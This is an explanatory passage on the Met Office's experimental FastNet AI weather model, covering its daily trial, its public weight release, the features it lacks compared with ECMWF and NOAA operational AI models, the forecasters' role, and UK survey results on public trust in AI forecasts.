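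A model trained on the CRPS is the better choice for a user who needs probabilities, because it provides both sharp forecasts and a measure of uncertainty. FastNet's method is most useful for someone who needs a single realistic forecast or already has a deterministic model to improve. No model in the table combines sharp forecasts, a measure of uncertainty and enforced conservation, but the methods are compatible. Sha and colleagues designed their corrections to work with any network, so an ensemble model could apply them to each of its forecasts.

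## Is FastNet ready for public forecasts, and would people trust it?

FastNet is not ready for public forecasts. At the end of 2026, the Met Office still runs it as an experiment and asks people not to rely on the results. Other agencies already run AI models operationally, so the remaining obstacles are more about FastNet than AI forecasting in general. Trust is a separate problem. In a survey the Met Office announced in August 2026, about half as many people had confidence in AI forecasts as in conventional ones.

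### The daily trial

Every day, the Met Office runs FastNet from its own analysis and publishes sample maps of the forecast. They show temperature at two metres and wind at ten metres, 72 hours ahead, beside the Global Model's forecast and an analysis, so anyone can compare them by eye. The Met Office calls this a "non-operational trial" and rules out commercial use of the maps.

The Met Office is also assessing AI forecasts live and on past cases as it works towards using FastNet in its operational systems. Current development covers global forecasts and regional ones for the UK. In 2024, Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, said the aim was to give forecasters an AI model to evaluate within 12 months, according to the Met Office's *AI crucial to tackling environmental challenges*. The evaluation has since begun, but the July 2026 press release gives no date for operational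 use.

In that release, Kirstine Dale said the Met Office was "only making operational changes when the weight of scientific evidence is clear" and that a model must also perform well across a range of uses. She gave no numerical threshold, but the Met Office describes its existing procedure for upgrades in *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. It runs the new system alongside the current one, so both forecast the same weather, and switches only after testing. The trial has to last long enough to include dangerous weather, since a trial in a quiet summer would show little about how well the system forecasts winter storms.

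### The public release

Anyone can download the weights of FastNet 1.1, the numbers produced by training, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute suggest using this first public release to compare models, study notable weather events, or see how a forecast responds to changes in the starting conditions. They rule out using it for operational forecasting, safety-critical decisions or public warnings. The release lets people make forecasts but not train the model further, and the model card lists the code repository as "in preparation".

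The card's header gives a Creative Commons licence, but its text gives the UK's Open Government Licence. Both allow commercial use with credit to the source, so the difference should matter little. The developers excluded uses they think the model isn't fit for, and a company that ignored those exclusions would be taking a risk with its customers.

The card's training summary also omits the gradient and wind-speed terms, though it lists squared error and the spectral loss. This gap matters more to researchers, who would need to confirm that the public weights were trained with both terms before using the weights to test those changes.

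Version 1.1 is unlikely to be used for public forecasts. The developers plan no more updates to its code and are building version 2 with Anemoi, the open-source software that ECMWF and several national weather services develop together. ECMWF builds its own AI models with Anemoi, so the move should make it easier to borrow solutions to the problems below. The developers must also carry the July research over to the new model and test it again.

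### What FastNet still lacks

The table compares FastNet's public version with AIFS Single, its closest equivalent in operation at ECMWF.

| | FastNet v1.1 | AIFS Single v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | about 104 km | about 30 km |
| Rain and snow | None | Total precipitation, snow cover and snow depth |
| Ocean waves | None | Height, direction and period |
| Fine-tuned on operational analyses | No | Yes |
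| Status | Research release | Operational since May 2026 |

Each cell of FastNet's grid covers about 10,800 square kilometres, roughly the area of Devon and Cornwall combined, so about 23 cells would cover the UK. The developers have also trained a version with a finer 31-kilometre grid, but they tested the new loss functions on the coarser one. In 2024, the Met Office suggested that a single AI model might eventually combine global coverage with fine local detail. The experimental UK model by Chappell and colleagues is a step towards this.

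FastNet does not forecast precipitation, which is a more basic problem because a public forecast has to tell people whether it will rain. Flood forecasters also need to know how much will fall and whether it will fall as snow. If 20 millimetres of precipitation fall at 3 °C, most of the water runs off towards rivers, but at −3 °C it stays on the ground as snow. FastNet could supply only the temperature for this calculation. It also does not forecast cloud, visibility or gusts.

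An AI model's forecasts can get worse even when its live starting data improves. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, which made its analysis more accurate. But when Clare and colleagues started the first version of AIFS from the new analysis, errors in temperature at two metres rose by up to 20%, because the model had learned from old analyses with different statistical patterns. Fine-tuning on samples of the new analysis solved most of the problem. A small loss of accuracy remained for Arctic temperatures, probably because the samples included little winter data.

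ECMWF (2026) now expects most upgrades to its physics-based system to require an upgrade to AIFS too. FastNet could have the same difficulty, with the further disadvantage that its developers trained it on ERA5, not on the Met Office's analyses. They might therefore have to retrain and retest FastNet after each major change to the Global Model.

In the longer term, AI models might not need an analysis. ECMWF has a prototype, AI-DOP, that forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of observations and can produce results within minutes of new ones arriving. Past tests used carefully prepared data, but a live system must handle gaps, delays and faulty readings. FastNet's developers avoid much of this work because the physics-based system's data assimilation deals with many of these problems before FastNet's forecast begins.

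The Met Office also supplies products to aviation, energy companies and other industries, and many of these products combine several variables. On a cold, still winter day under high pressure, demand for electricity is high and wind farms produce little. A forecast with the right temperature but too much wind would overestimate the supply when the grid was under most strain. The July research is relevant because it deals with how well pressure and wind fit together. *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?* describes the Met Office's early work with its industry teams on products for the next generation of forecasts. FastNet's developers have not published tests of such products.

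The Met Office also wants to base its forecasts on ensembles. FastNet could produce one by running from varied starting conditions, a method that Daub and colleagues describe as common with physics-based models. The new loss function might help, since in the Canadian tests with GraphCast, forecasts from different starting times spread apart more realistically after retraining. But the spread must also match the real uncertainty, which would need a separate test.

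### The forecaster's role

The Met Office does not plan to let an AI model issue forecasts by itself. In its account of AI innovation, it describes how meteorologists check model output, judge its uncertainty and turn it into guidance. A central team, the Expert Weather Hub, advises on changes to model output, and Met Office meteorologists work alongside air traffic controllers, National Highways and the armed forces. The Met Office expects its meteorologists to combine results from AI and physics-based models.

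Sharper AI forecasts would make it easier for meteorologists to recognise a front or the core of a storm, but harder to see how uncertain the forecast is. A blurred five-day forecast looks uncertain, while a sharp one can show a storm in one precise place when many others are possible. Forecasters would have to judge that uncertainty from other forecasts.

### AI models already in operation

ECMWF has the most experience of running AI forecasts as a public service. It put AIFS Single into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July. ECMWF calls a system operational when it is openly available and supported around the clock. ECMWF (2026) announced the second version of both models on 12 May 2026. The new version added ocean waves, with wave height errors about 10% lower than the physics-based system's. Europe's flood forecasting service already uses AIFS Single.

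Clare and colleagues report that AIFS Single v2 is somewhat less smooth than its predecessor and represents rising and sinking air more realistically. These improvements did not lead directly to better accuracy scores, so an agency that judged upgrades by average error alone could miss them. This supports the Met Office's interest in measuring FastNet's realism separately.

ECMWF tentatively scheduled a third version for the last quarter of 2026. On 4 December, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) still described the ensemble as ECMWF's operational medium-range model and introduced a separate, experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The new model uses the same coarse grid as FastNet v1.1 but advances 24 hours per step, which cuts the number of steps to week six from around 240 to around 40. From the second week to the sixth, the new model is as skilful as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

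Even so, ECMWF has kept its physics-based system. In its 2026 plans, ECMWF says only this system can supply the full range of products at the resolution users need, and that standalone AI systems "are not yet operationally proven".

The United States has gone further in combining AI and physics-based models. In December 2025, NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency, introduced an AI model for single forecasts, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that merges the AI ensemble with the agency's physics-based one. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the AI ensemble stayed skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based ensemble in early results, and the hybrid consistently beat both.

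Combining models helps because they make partly different errors. Suppose two forecasts each have an RMSE of 2 °C. Their average has an RMSE of about 1.4 °C if their errors are unrelated, and about 1.9 °C if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. FastNet could therefore be useful to the Met Office without beating the Global Model, provided its errors differ enough from the Global Model's.

### What the public thinks

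In a survey, the Met Office asked more than 6,000 UK adults how accurate they thought each type of forecast was, and how confident they would be in using it for everyday and high-stakes decisions. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*, which also published the FastNet paper, and Meteorological Technology International reported them on 24 August 2026.

The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80% of respondents would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and 45% thought AI forecasts would be. The announcement does not give the exact wording of the questions or the dates of the fieldwork.

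TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reported that 11% of respondents were "very confident" in AI forecasts and 30% in traditional ones. Its totals for everyone who expressed confidence, 49.4% for AI forecasts and 87.7% for traditional ones, are higher than the Met Office's. The two sets of totals may refer to different questions. For example, one may cover only everyday decisions and the other both everyday and important ones.

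Some of the gap reflects uncertainty rather than distrust. About a fifth of respondents said they did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based forecasts. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate and 79% thought physics-based ones were, which narrows the gap from 33 percentage points to about 23. Edward Pope, who led the study, called the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since most people have had no direct experience of AI forecasts.

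People's answers about a hypothetical forecast may also differ from what they do when a warning arrives. A survey after the Met Office's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026 found that 96% of people in the area knew about it, and 97% of those took action. The survey does not show whether fewer would have acted if an AI model had contributed to the warning.

### Confidence and reliability

Public confidence is a poor guide to whether a forecast is reliable, because people can distrust a good forecast that is new or trust a bad one that looks convincing. To demonstrate reliability, researchers have to compare live forecasts with what happened, over a long period and in many places. For example, in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's operational AI and physics-based ensembles with readings from more than 9,000 weather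 stations. They used forecasts from July to November 2025, both before and after statistical correction. The US National Weather Service has published continuing comparisons for its AI models since June 2026, as it announced in *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026).

The July research on FastNet provides some evidence that the model is reliable, because keeping storms at a realistic strength removes a known fault. But the tests did not use live starting data or weather stations, and the rate of false alarms for damaging winds is still unknown. The live trial could provide this missing evidence if the Met Office published its scores as well as its daily maps.

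The research has even less bearing on public confidence, since the survey had no questions about FastNet or sharper forecasts. Pope expects trust to grow through experience, and a calculation shows how starting opinions could affect the pace. A person's starting opinion can be represented as a set of imaginary past forecasts, some good and some bad. Someone with almost no opinion might start with one of each. After ten real forecasts, nine of them good, this person would estimate the accuracy at 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. A firmer sceptic who started with ten good and ten bad would estimate it at 19 ÷ 30, or 63%, after the same ten forecasts.

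People can learn about AI forecasts this way only if they know which forecasts use AI. The Met Office expects to blend AI with physics-based models, so most people will probably see a single forecast and judge it as a whole.
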